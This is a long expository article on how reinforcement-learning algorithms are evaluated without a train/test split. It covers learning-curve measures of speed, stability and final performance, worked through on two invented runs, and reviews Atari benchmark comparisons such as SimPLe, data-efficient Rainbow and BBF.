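# Evaluating reinforcement-learning algorithms without a train/test split: sample efficiency, policy stability and asymptotic gains

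## Why reinforcement learning has no standard train/test split

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Go and Atari video games, to control robots, and to adapt large language models to human preferences. Supervised learning, by contrast, fits a model to a fixed set of examples with known correct answers.

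The standard way to evaluate a model in supervised learning is to hold back some of the examples and test the finished model on them. Reinforcement learning has no standard equivalent. Most experiments score an agent on the same task it learned, and researchers judge the algorithm by how the scores change during training.

### A small maze

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a long guide to running experiments in the field, starts with a simple maze. The agent begins at a fixed point and has to reach a goal region. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the walls, the start, the goal and the reward rule. On each step the agent observes its position, picks a direction and moves a fixed distance, plus a little random noise. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it was. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the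 attempt, which is called an episode. Every other step earns 0. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In the maze, it gives a preferred direction, or a probability for each direction, at every position.

The return is the total reward of one episode. A plain total would be 1 for every successful trip through the maze, however long the agent wandered, so the designers discount late rewards:

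G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards on successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is 0.99. The shortest route takes 15 steps and gives a return of about 0.86. A trip of 17 steps gives about 0.84, and one of 200 steps about 0.13. In Atari games, by contrast, agents usually discount rewards inside their learning rule, while researchers report the undiscounted score. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that most agents therefore optimise a different quantity from the one used to compare them.

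Patterson and colleagues trained an agent in the maze for 30,000 steps using a learning algorithm called Expected Sarsa. One complete training of one agent is a run, and a plot of return against the steps taken so far is its learning curve. The curve starts just below 0.2 because the agent happened to reach the goal within its first 200 steps. It then stays near zero for a while because the next episode took so long that the discounted reward was almost nothing. By the end it fluctuates between 0.84 and 0.86, close to the best possible return.

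Two runs of the same algorithm can give quite different results. Randomness comes from the environment, the agent's choices and, if the agent uses a neural network, the network's initial weights. A number called the random seed fixes all this randomness. When Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents in the same maze, they found a wide gap between the best and the worst. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained ten agents with one algorithm on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves differed so much that a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016, as if they came from two different algorithms.

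Hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, matter at least as much. In the same experiments PPO, a widely used algorithm, ended with an average return of 2,201 on HalfCheetah when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, and −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Anyone who compares two algorithms has to choose such settings for both, and supervised learning has a well-established procedure for making that choice.

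### The supervised routine

Suppose a researcher wants to predict house prices from a table of past sales. The researcher divides the table into training, validation and test sets. The learning method has a hyperparameter λ, a penalty that discourages over-complicated functions, and the researcher fits one function on the training set for each of λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.5. If the function with λ = 0.1 has the lowest validation error, the researcher fits a final function with that value on the training and validation data together, and measures its error once on the test set. This gives a fair estimate of the error on new houses, because neither the fitting nor the choice of λ used the test data.

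Holding out a test set wastes data when the table is small, so researchers turn to cross-validation. They divide the data into k parts, or folds, fit a function on all folds but one, measure its error on the remaining fold, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. With 100 sales and five folds, they fit five functions, each on 80 sales, and test each on the other 20. The average error, (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k, is a reasonable estimate of how well a function fitted on all the data will do, even though each error comes from a slightly different function. External cross-validation uses this average to estimate how well a method will perform in use. Internal cross-validation uses it to choose hyperparameters, which makes that choice part of the learning method.

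Both versions depend on the table, which exists before learning starts and stays the same whichever function the researcher fits. The recorded price of a house is the right answer for every function tested on it.

### Where the routine breaks down

The maze agent starts with no table of data and generates records only as it moves. Each record lists the agent's position, the direction it took, the reward it got and the position it reached. A researcher could save all 30,000 records and split them into folds afterwards, but the folds would contain only the consequences of moves that this one agent made. If a new policy turns left where the old agent turned right, the saved records may contain nothing about what lies to the left, and the researcher could not then judge whether the new policy chose well.

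The data also depend on what the agent has learned so far. An agent that knows the short route gathers records along it, while a beginner gathers records of dead ends. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *A Snapshot of Influence* when they tried to trace an agent's behaviour back to single training records. They conclude that "no fixed, universal validation set exists" because experience changes the policy, which then produces the next experience. Instead, in each round of training they use the records that the current policy has just collected as validation data, and they replace them in the next round.

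The same circular dependence complicates cross-validation, which relies on leaving data out. If a researcher removes one house from the table, the fitted function changes but the other houses stay the same. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that removing a record from a reinforcement-learning run changes both the policy and the data that later policies collect. The size of the second effect is less clear. Liu and colleagues estimated the influence of training records with and without it, then checked both estimates by removing data and retraining. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the rank correlations were 0.192 with the effect and 0.191 without it, and on HalfCheetah both were 0.218. Including the change in later data therefore made hardly any difference to the accuracy of the estimates, though the test covered only two successive rounds of training. The test also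 concerned the influence of records on one training process, whereas a validation set has to serve for many different policies.

Patterson and colleagues put most weight on a third difference, which would remain even if the data were better behaved. In the house-price example, a finished function goes into use, and cross-validation estimates its error. In online reinforcement learning, where the agent learns while it is at work, the learning algorithm itself goes into use, together with its hyperparameters. The researcher puts it into the maze with no experience and watches it learn. There is no earlier training phase and no training data to divide, so the researcher first sees how the algorithm performs when it is already deployed. As Patterson and colleagues put it, "we evaluate a learning algorithm rather than a learned model". They also sketch a looser analogy in which whole environments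 take the place of data points, but it does not help someone who cares about a single maze.

Researchers often test an agent on new episodes from the simulator, but new episodes of the same task are a weak substitute for unseen data, and in an environment without randomness they are no substitute at all. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, using the standard collection of Atari games, where the same sequence of actions originally always led to the same outcome. They ran a deliberately crude program, the Brute, which searches for a good sequence of actions and replays it. On Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for DQN, the neural-network algorithm that had made the games famous as a test. No number of new episodes of the original game would have revealed that the Brute was replaying a memorised sequence. When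 they changed the environment to repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 25% on each step, the Brute fell to 148 points, and DQN scored 687.

The lack of a standard split is also partly due to habit. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026), a paper on insurance, traces it to the field's origins in games, where data are plentiful. Researchers who can always generate more experience tend to train agents with different settings on several seeds and keep the settings with the best average. Insurance data are scarce, so the paper uses a split. Its agent estimates how much an insurer still has to pay on each open claim and revises the estimate over time. These estimates do not affect how the claims develop, so the historical payments remain valid for any policy, and the paper can train on the first 40 calendar periods and test on the later ones. The split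 has to be chronological because random folds would let the agent learn from the future. The case supports the diagnosis of Hu and colleagues that a held-out set makes sense when the agent's actions do not affect the outside data.

### Scoring during learning and scoring a frozen policy

Without a test set, researchers must choose which episodes to use for evaluation. One option is to use the episodes that the agent plays while it learns. The return from these episodes is called the online return, and the maze curve above plots it. It includes the reward lost to exploration, which means trying actions that the agent does not currently rate as best. The maze agent chose its direction at random on about one step in five.

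The other option is to pause training at regular intervals, run a frozen copy of the current policy for a number of test episodes, and then resume training. The average return over those episodes, called the offline return, becomes one point on the learning curve.

Online return suits an agent that has to learn on the job, where every bad episode has consequences for someone, while offline return suits one that can practise freely and then work with a fixed policy. Poole and Mackworth make the same distinction in *Evaluating RL Algorithms*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence. If the agent has time to learn safely beforehand, the final policy may matter most, but an agent that learns in use may never be able to stop exploring, so the reward it earns along the way matters more. Deployments can also combine the two. The insurance paper proposes that a company use a frozen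 model for its actual estimates while a clone keeps learning from new claims, until the clone does well enough to take over.

Machado and colleagues object to scoring only the finished policy, because an agent could explore and perform badly throughout training, switch to good behaviour for the test, and receive a high score. They want agents that improve continually, so they recommend reporting the average return of the last episodes played during training. The objection matters less for a robot that practises in a simulator, where bad episodes use only computing time, than for one that practises in a warehouse, where they may be the main expense.

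The offline return can be lower than the online return, because switching off a frozen policy's random actions does not always improve its score. Machado and colleagues report that on the Atari games, policies that keep a few random actions tend to score better than policies without any. Plots of online and offline return look much alike, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which one each paper used.

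### Steps instead of episodes

The horizontal axis of a learning curve can count episodes or steps, and the choice can change which algorithm looks better. Patterson and colleagues imagine two agents in a maze. One builds a model of its surroundings and explores thoroughly, spending 9,999 steps on its first episode. The other builds no model and finds the goal after 100 steps. On a plot against episodes, the first agent is nearly optimal by episode two and seems to learn much faster, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience. On a plot against steps, its advantage may largely disappear, because the second agent has completed many more episodes by step 9,999.

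In a maze, counting episodes favours agents that take longer to finish. In many Atari games it favours agents that learn early, because better players survive longer and so get more data from the same number of episodes. Machado and colleagues warn that this can magnify the differences between algorithms. A fixed number of steps gives every agent the same amount of experience in both cases and makes computing time easier to predict.

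A learning curve needs a value at every step, but the return is known only when an episode ends. Patterson and colleagues therefore assign an episode's return to each of its steps, which makes the curve of a single run look like a staircase. An episode of 50 steps with a return of −100 contributes the value −100 fifty times. This affects averages a great deal. For example, suppose a maze agent wanders for 1,000 steps in its first episode, with a return of almost 0, and then makes ten perfect trips of 15 steps, each with a return of 0.86. The average per episode is 0.78, but the average per step is only 0.11 because the first episode accounts for 1,000 of the 1,150 steps.

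Researchers also have to say what they count as a step. Atari agents commonly repeat each chosen action for four screen frames, so they see four times as many frames as they make decisions. When the step budget runs out in the middle of an episode, some researchers stop there and others let the agent finish. The choice usually makes a negligible difference.

### How fast, how steady, how high

Researchers use a learning curve, which plots return against training steps, to try to answer three questions that together stand in for the test score: how fast the return rises, how steadily the run holds a level it has reached, and how high the return ends up. In the maze, these questions are how many of the 30,000 steps pass before the agent finds a short route, whether it later goes back to taking long routes, and how close its return finally gets to 0.86. The maze is unusual in that its designers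 know the best possible return. For most tasks nobody knows it, so researchers can only measure how high the return gets within the number of steps they can run. None of the three measures shows how well the agent would do in a different maze.

In the house-price example the researcher tests one finished function, so steadiness has no close counterpart there. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a sequence of policies that can improve, deteriorate and recover many times. Researchers usually do not know each policy's true average return, so they estimate it from episodes. The last policy may not be the best. In supervised learning, a validation set would help researchers choose among the versions, but in reinforcement learning they commonly keep the last policy or the best of a few they happened to test.

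Sample efficiency, policy stability and asymptotic gains are hard to measure. Poole and Mackworth take three measures from a plot of cumulative reward: how far the total falls before it starts to rise, when it returns to zero, and its slope at the end. The first two describe losses during learning and the third describes the quality of the settled policy, but none measures stability. Patterson and colleagues note that there are no agreed definitions of learning speed or stability, so each researcher has to choose and justify a threshold, a time window or an average.

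## The three measures computed on one pair of learning curves

The choice of threshold, window or average can decide which of two algorithms looks better. Two invented runs, A and B, make this easy to check by hand. Each lasts 1 million steps, with a test every 100,000 steps. The scores are the offline returns from these tests.

| Steps (thousands) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
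|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 70 | 95 | 100 |

A learns quickly and settles at 80. B starts slowly, overtakes A at 700,000 steps, falls to 70 on the next test and finishes at 100. In the formulas below, R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ are the scores on the n = 10 successive tests, and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ are the numbers of steps taken by each test.

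### Steps to threshold

To measure speed, the researcher picks a return h that counts as good enough and finds the first test that reaches it:

T(h) = the smallest tᵢ for which Rᵢ ≥ h

With h = 70, A needs 300,000 steps and B needs 600,000, so A looks twice as fast. Other thresholds give other answers.

| Threshold | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 70 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 80 | 400,000 | 700,000 |
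| 90 | never | 700,000 |

A reaches each of the thresholds 50, 70 and 80 in 300,000 fewer steps than B, but only B reaches 90. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a survey of methods that reuse what an agent learned on one task to speed up learning on another, warn that the threshold may be arbitrary. Researchers can try a range of thresholds, but they then get a curve of times instead of a single number. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026), a paper on robot control, includes such a curve to show that its comparison does not depend on one threshold.

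The same paper interpolates between tests. B scored 60 at 500,000 steps and 75 at 600,000, so a straight line between the two scores reaches 70 at about 567,000 steps.

A run that never reaches the threshold still needs a value. Setting the time to infinity is accurate, but a single such run makes the average over many runs infinite. The researcher can instead use the length of the run, which gives A a time of 1 million steps, 300,000 more than B. If the researcher had trained both for 10 million steps and A had stayed at 80, the gap would have been 9.3 million, although A had learned nothing more and B had crossed 90 at the same point.

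Researchers can also take the threshold from the competing algorithm. *ChronoSRL* (2026), which trains simulated agents to reach goals, smooths the curve over three tests and then counts the steps its method needs to match the final score of the strongest competing algorithm. If A is that algorithm, the threshold for B is 80. B's raw score reaches it at 700,000 steps. When each score is averaged with the two before it, B's score is 78.3 at 800,000 steps and passes 80 only at 900,000.

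### Lucky crossings and consecutive results

Because there are no agreed definitions, Patterson and colleagues suggest using one threshold for both speed and stability. Speed is the number of steps before the agent crosses the threshold, and stability is how often it falls below it afterwards. One lucky test can distort both measures. Suppose B had scored 72 instead of 10 on its first test because the episodes happened to go well. B would then have reached the threshold of 70 after 100,000 steps, ahead of A, and its next four scores, 20, 30, 45 and 60, would count as four lapses. B would look fast and unstable even though it had barely begun to learn.

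Their remedy is to require several consecutive results above the threshold, say three, before the crossing counts. The lucky 72 then has no effect. A still passes at 70, with scores of 70, 80 and 80. B also passes, with 75, 90 and 70, if a score equal to the threshold counts. If the score must be higher than the threshold, the 70 ends the sequence and B does not pass within the run.

With a threshold of 90, B fails the rule under either reading. It scores 90 at 700,000 steps, drops to 70 on the next test, and then scores 95 and 100, so the run ends at 1 million steps one result short of three. A also fails, so the rule does not distinguish a run that has just scored 100 from one that has stayed at 80 for 600,000 steps. B would have passed with one more test at 90 or above. Any run that first reaches 90 at 900,000 steps or later cannot pass.

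Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, a study of agents in small grid worlds, requires two consecutive results and counts the threshold as crossed at the second. Under that rule B reaches 90 at 1 million steps. It reaches 90 at 700,000 steps if the researcher requires only one result, and never does if the researcher requires three. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that three has no theoretical basis. They want enough results to filter out luck, but requiring a long sequence would make the measure reflect stability as well as speed. Even with two results, Reveron-Fonseca found that noise in the test episodes accounted for most of the variation in the verdicts.

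### Area under the learning curve

The area under the learning curve covers the whole run and needs no threshold. With evenly spaced tests, the simplest version is the average score:

M = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

A averages 70 and B averages 59.5. *ChronoSRL* computes its area this way, as the mean of 100 tests. *AltNet* (2025) joins neighbouring scores with straight lines and adds up the areas of the resulting strips:

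area = Σ ½(Rᵢ + Rᵢ₊₁)(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

This gives an area of 65 million for A and 54 million for B. Dividing by the number of steps puts the areas back on the scale of the scores. The result is 65 and 54 if we divide by the full 1 million steps, or 72.2 and 60 if we divide by the 900,000 steps between the first and last tests. A is ahead by a similar margin in every version, but readers cannot compare areas from two papers without knowing which version each paper used.

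Percentages need even more care because they change when a constant is added to every score. To measure the benefit of earlier learning, Taylor and Stone divide the difference between two areas by the smaller area. Applying the same ratio to the averages here, A's lead of 10.5 points is 17.6% of B's score. If the game gave a bonus of 100 points in every episode regardless of play, the lead would still be 10.5 points, but the ratio would fall to 6.6%.

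*AltNet* presents the area as a measure that combines speed, stability and final performance, so a high value means that the agent kept up its performance throughout. Machado and colleagues disagree about stability. On the Atari game Centipede, an older algorithm called Sarsa(λ), which used hand-designed features of the screen, scored highly early on and then collapsed. DQN had a much lower best score but was steadier, yet Sarsa(λ) looked much better by area. Reversing B's ten scores, so that it started at 100 and ended at 10, would leave its average at 59.5, which supports Machado and colleagues. The area does penalise a run that spends a long time at low scores, but it doesn't show when those scores came.

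The area also depends on when training stops. If both runs continue, with A scoring 80 and B scoring 100, B gains 20 points on A with each new test. B is 105 points behind in total after ten tests, so it takes the lead on the sixteenth, at 1.6 million steps. Taylor and Stone note that a slow learner with a slightly higher plateau eventually collects more total reward than a fast one, so they recommend the measure for tasks with a well-defined duration. The textbook section *Evaluating RL Algorithms* defines one algorithm as dominating another if its cumulative reward is consistently higher. If the scores were rewards earned during training, A would dominate B only for the first 1.5 million steps. But the scores are offline returns, so neither average measures what the agents earned while exploring.

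### The final-window average

For the level that a run reaches, researchers average the last k tests:

F(k) = (Rₙ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + Rₙ) / k

Over the last three tests, A averages 80 and B averages 88.3. B also leads over every other window of up to six tests, and its six-test average is 81.7. A seven-test window includes B's score of 45 at 400,000 steps, and A leads by 80 to 76.4.

Patterson and colleagues give the last 10% of the learning curve as an example of a window for measuring an agent's plateau. On these curves that window contains a single test, so B's result of 100 comes from one batch of episodes. Testing every 10,000 steps would have put ten results in the same window. Window sizes vary in practice. *ChronoSRL* averages the last 5% of its tests, while *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) averages the last 25 of 100 epochs, or rounds of training. A wide window reduces noise, but on a curve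 that is still rising it also includes older and worse policies.

The window can also be summarised by its worst result, which Patterson and colleagues propose for tasks such as landing a helicopter, where good landings cannot make up for a crash. By the worst of the last three tests, A beats B by 80 to 70. Each test score is still an average over episodes, so a researcher who cares about crashes would also have to look at the individual landings.

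F(k) estimates asymptotic performance only if the curve has levelled off. A's curve has levelled off, but B gained 5 points on its last test, and its scores don't show where it would stop improving. Taylor and Stone note that it can be hard to tell whether a learner has converged, and that convergence may take prohibitively long. Some researchers instead estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to the scores.

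### Spread and the largest drop

A common measure of stability is the standard deviation of the scores in the final window:

S(k) = √[ Σ (Rᵢ − F(k))² / (k − 1) ], summed over the last k tests

The standard deviation of A's last three tests is 0. For B's, the distances from the average of 88.3 are −18.3, 6.7 and 11.7, which give a standard deviation of about 16. Not all of this is instability, because B's figure combines its recovery from the bad test at 800,000 steps with its continued improvement to a new best, and the standard deviation does not distinguish the two. A run that climbed smoothly through 70, 85 and 100 would have a standard deviation of 15 even though its score never fell.

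Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, avoid the problem by measuring the spread of the changes in score between tests instead of the spread of the scores themselves. The smooth climb has changes of 15 and 15, so their spread is zero. B's last three changes are −20, 25 and 5, and their standard deviation is about 23. Chan and colleagues use a different measure of spread, as part of a larger set of reliability metrics, but the subtraction serves the same purpose.

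They also adapt a measure from finance called drawdown, the distance between the current value and the highest value so far. The largest drop in a run is then:

D = the largest value of max(R₁, …, Rᵢ) − Rᵢ, over all tests i

D is 0 for A and 20 for B, whose score fell from 90 to 70. Improvement cannot raise D, because the drawdown at a new best score is 0. The smooth climb would also score 0.

The largest drop depends heavily on how often the researcher tests. If the researcher had tested B only every 200,000 steps, starting at 200,000, the scores would have been 20, 45, 75, 70 and 100, and the largest drop would have been 5. If the tests had started at 100,000, the scores would have been 10, 30, 60, 90 and 95, with no drop. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing drawdowns only between experiments that test at the same frequency. Noise makes the drop look larger. Machado and colleagues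 point out that the best score of a run overstates the agent's best performance, because the highest of many noisy results is partly luck. This also overstates the drop from that score, and even an agent whose true level never changes will show one.

Researchers should compute the drop for each run before they average over runs. Suppose the original run of B's algorithm scores 90, 70, 95 and 100 on the last four tests, and a second run scores 70, 90, 70 and 100. Each run drops by 20 points once, but the average of the two runs is 80, 80, 82.5 and 100, which never falls.

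### Late-stage improvement and the stopping point

Late-stage improvement is the gain over the later part of training. The simplest version subtracts the score at the halfway point from the final score:

L = Rₙ − Rₘ, where m = n/2

B gains 40 points in the second half, from 60 to 100, and A gains none. Comparing the averages of the two halves would instead give A a gain of 20 points, because its first half includes the early scores of 20 and 50. This would measure A's early learning a second time.

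*Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) reports a gain of this kind for a language model trained to predict people's opinions. Accuracy on a fixed set of 283 validation questions rose 3.6 points in the first 150 training steps, from 21.4% to 25.0%, and 0.4 points in the next 150, to 25.4%.

A gain near zero can have more than one cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, distinguishes a saturated run, which has already reached most of the performance the model is capable of on the task, from a stalled run, which has lost its learning signal. In this kind of training, the model produces a group of answers to each question and learns from the differences in their rewards. In a stalled run, the answers in each group earn the same reward early on, so the model has nothing to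 learn from. In a saturated run, the rewards still differ, but their average stays near a ceiling. The learning curve may look flat in both cases, so A's seven scores of 80 fit either explanation.

The gain can also be negative. *DynamAuction* (2026) trained PPO to bid in repeated auctions, then extended the training from 5 million steps to 50 million. In one run, the reward on 1,000 test campaigns fell from 3.59 at 5 million steps to 3.31 at 10 million and 2.61 at 50 million. The other two runs also got worse.

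The stopping point therefore affects every measure. As it moves within the last 500,000 steps, the winner between A and B changes more than once.

| Stop at | Last score (A / B) | Average of last three (A / B) | Average since the start (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 80 / 60 | 76.7 / 45 | 60 / 33 |
| 700,000 | 80 / 90 | 80 / 75 | 65.7 / 47.1 |
| 800,000 | 80 / 70 | 80 / 78.3 | 67.5 / 50 |
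| 900,000 | 80 / 95 | 80 / 85 | 68.9 / 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 80 / 100 | 80 / 88.3 | 70 / 59.5 |

When the runs are ranked by their latest score, B takes the lead at 700,000 steps, A retakes it at 800,000 and B takes it again at 900,000. On the average of the last three tests, the lead changes once, between 800,000 and 900,000 steps. On the average since the start, A leads throughout. Ranking the runs by their best score so far can give yet another result. At 800,000 steps, A's latest score is 80 and B's is 70, but B's best so far is 90.

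Published results show reversals of the same kind. *RewardFlow* (2026) trained a small vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. After 100 training steps, the model solved 22.9% of the puzzles when trained with the algorithm GRPO and 16.7% with RLOO, a close relative. After 200 steps, RLOO led by 41.4% to 39.1%. The reversal did not affect the paper's main conclusion, because both algorithms were baselines for its own method, which was well ahead at both points, but it would have mattered a great deal in a paper comparing GRPO with RLOO.

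With so many defensible choices, a researcher can usually find one that favours a preferred algorithm. Patterson and colleagues advise exploring several measures first, then settling on a choice before running the final comparison on additional or different environments. Machado and colleagues reduce the effect of this choice by reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. They also published their full learning curves, so a reader who prefers another stopping point can compare algorithms there without retraining the agents.

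## Sample efficiency at a fixed data budget: the Atari benchmarks

Researchers can measure sample efficiency with a single number by fixing the number of steps in advance and comparing returns at that point. This requires no threshold, but they still have to choose the budget. Research on Atari games has settled on two budgets, one 500 times as large as the other, and settings that work well at one often do badly at the other.

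The Arcade Learning Environment lets a program play games from the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, through an emulator. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) offered it as a test of whether one method can handle many different tasks, and reported results on more than 55 games.

### From 200 million frames to 100,000 steps

Bellemare and colleagues trained their agents for a fixed number of episodes. The larger of today's budgets dates from 2015, when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained DQN for 200 million frames per game. Later researchers kept that length so that they could compare their scores with DQN's. At 60 frames a second it amounts to 926 hours of continuous play, or about 38 days. (Castro writes 38 hours, evidently a slip for days.)

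Frame skipping, which repeats each chosen action for several frames, simplifies the learning problem and speeds up the experiment. Bellemare and colleagues repeated each action for five frames. DQN used four, which is now the usual value. With four, 200 million frames contain 50 million agent steps. Researchers usually state the large budget in frames and the small one in steps. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, call this "frustratingly confusing", and their footnote converts 200 million frames into 500,000 actions instead of 50 million.

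The small budget is 100,000 agent steps, or 400,000 frames. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because people can learn these games in minutes, while the best algorithms needed weeks of play. Its agent collected 16 batches of 6,400 steps, 102,400 in all, which take 114 minutes in real time. The professional tester behind the standard human scores had roughly the same amount of time to practise.

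The benchmark, now known as Atari 100k, uses 26 games. Kaiser and colleagues kept only the games on which their own method or its main competitor beat random play within 100,000 steps, or about two hours of game time.

### Human-normalised scores

A point in Pong is worth far more than a point in Battle Zone, so raw scores cannot be averaged across games. Researchers rescale them with two reference scores, one from an agent that presses buttons at random and one from a human player:

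human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

On Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human tester earns 30.5. An agent that earns 12.7 points has a normalized score of (12.7 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 0.38, where 0 means random play and 1 means parity with the tester.

Normalized scores depend heavily on how well the human tester played each game. The tester scored only 12.1 on Boxing, so an agent that scores 75 gets a normalized score of 6.2. On Private Eye the tester scored 69,571, so an agent needs about 7,000 points to reach 0.1. A high average can therefore come from a few games in which the tester was weak.

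The reference scores have changed little since 2015. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still takes both of its reference scores from Mnih and colleagues. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) distinguishes an average-human reference from a best-human one. A score of 1 on the first scale means human-level play, and a score above 1 on the second is better than the best recorded human.

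### SimPLe against Rainbow

Kaiser and colleagues built the 100,000-step test around their own algorithm, SimPLe, which learns a simulator of the game. The agent plays the real game, and a neural network learns to predict the next frame and reward from the last four frames and the chosen action. PPO then trains the policy in the simulated game. The improved policy collects more data from the real game, and the cycle repeats 15 times. Over a full run, the policy trains for about 15.2 million simulated steps.

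The main baseline was Rainbow, which adds six later improvements to DQN. Kaiser and colleagues counted how many steps Rainbow needed to match SimPLe's score at 100,000 steps. On more than half of the games it needed at least twice as many, and on Freeway more than ten times as many. Earlier methods had rarely been tested on so little data, so they had tuned Rainbow with some care, but for 1 million steps rather than 100,000.

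van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, suspected that the comparison was unfair. Rainbow stores past experience in a memory, called a replay buffer, and learns from random samples of it. Like a learned simulator, the buffer lets an agent spend more computation on the same data. It also never invents a false frame, so they expected it to do at least as well as an imperfect simulator that starts from the same stored frames. The standard settings, however, make little use of the buffer in a short run.

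| Setting | Rainbow for 200 million frames | Rainbow for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning update | every 4 steps | every step |
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Length of multi-step return | 3 | 20 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 |
| Hidden units in the network | 512 | 256 |

With the new settings, the agent makes 98,400 updates in 100,000 steps, instead of the 20,000 it would make with the standard ones. The length of the multi-step return is the number of real rewards the agent adds up before it relies on its own estimate of the rest. With a longer return, a reward affects the value estimates of earlier actions sooner. The paper's main text presents the first three rows as the only changes made for data efficiency, but the appendix also lists the higher learning rate and a smaller network.

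The retuned algorithm, usually called data-efficient Rainbow or DER, matched SimPLe's median human-normalised score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It replayed 3.2 million stored transitions, about a fifth of the number of simulated steps SimPLe used. According to the paper's text, it beat SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games, but the paper's table of scores shows 16.

The effect of the settings is clearest in the two Rainbows' scores after 100,000 steps. Kaiser and colleagues' version scored 524 on Road Runner and 0.1 on Freeway, while the retuned one scored 9,600 and 27.9. The retuned version did worse on a few games, including Gopher, where it scored 350 against 748.

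van Hasselt and colleagues also changed the settings one at a time. Updating every four steps did much more damage than shortening the multi-step return from 20 to 5, and even the agent with the shorter return roughly equalled SimPLe. Returns of 10 and 20 steps were statistically indistinguishable. When they kept the slow schedule and made each update four times larger, so that the agent replayed just as much data, it still performed significantly worse. Frequent updates therefore mattered in their own right.

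In a later revision of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that van Hasselt and colleagues, and separately Kacper Kielak, had tuned Rainbow to match SimPLe, and they count 13 games for each side. They add that van Hasselt and colleagues used SimPLe scores from the first draft, which Kaiser and colleagues had since improved. The tables support this, because the earlier scores match a version of SimPLe with shorter simulator training. The improved scores come from training the simulator five times longer, which gained SimPLe three games in the count with no extra real play.

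### BBF and the run past 100,000 steps

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reused stored data much more aggressively. Their algorithm, BBF, makes eight learning updates per agent step, or about 800,000 in 100,000 steps. Data-efficient Rainbow makes one update per step, and the original Rainbow makes one every four steps. So much training on so little data normally makes a network overfit its earliest experience. BBF therefore regularly resets the final layers of its network to random values, moves the earlier layers halfway towards random ones, and relearns from the replay buffer.

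The network is also much larger than DQN's, with 15 layers, each four times the usual width, instead of three convolutional layers. Size alone did not help, since performance collapsed when Schwarzer and colleagues widened the network of SR-SPR, BBF's predecessor.

After each reset, BBF shortens its multi-step return from 10 steps to 3 and raises its discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997. Schwarzer and colleagues base the change in return length on a theoretical result that longer returns converge faster but to a worse final level. Starting long and ending short is meant to gain some learning speed while still improving asymptotic performance.

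BBF's interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs pooled across games, passed the human level of 1 at 100,000 steps. An earlier agent, EfficientZero, had already done this, using 512 processor cores and four graphics cards for about 8.5 hours. BBF took 10 hours on one processor core and half a graphics card. Even so, Schwarzer and colleagues note that no agent had yet reached the human score on all 26 games without far more than two hours of data.

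*Bigger, Better, Faster* also tests whether BBF performs well only at 100,000 steps. The experiment trained BBF for 1 million steps on 55 games with its settings unchanged, alongside SR-SPR and SPR, an older algorithm on which SR-SPR builds. All three made two updates per step to save computing time. SPR and SR-SPR stagnated, and SR-SPR's lead over SPR at 100,000 steps had faded by 1 million. BBF kept improving. It matched DQN's final score before 200,000 steps, and by 1 million it had reached the level that Rainbow reaches after 20 million.

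This extension took 2.5 times as much computation as a standard BBF run because it used 2 million updates instead of 800,000. Comparing only SPR and SR-SPR at 100,000 steps would have shown an advantage that does not last.

### Rankings and experiment length

Kaiser and colleagues saw the same fading with SimPLe, which they ran with budgets from 20,000 to 1 million steps. It did poorly at 20,000 steps, did almost as well at 50,000 as at 100,000, and improved until 500,000, by which point PPO trained on the real game had caught up. On Pong, after 100,000 steps, SimPLe scored 12.8 and their Rainbow scored −19.5, close to the worst possible score of −21. After 500,000 steps, Rainbow scored 19.9.

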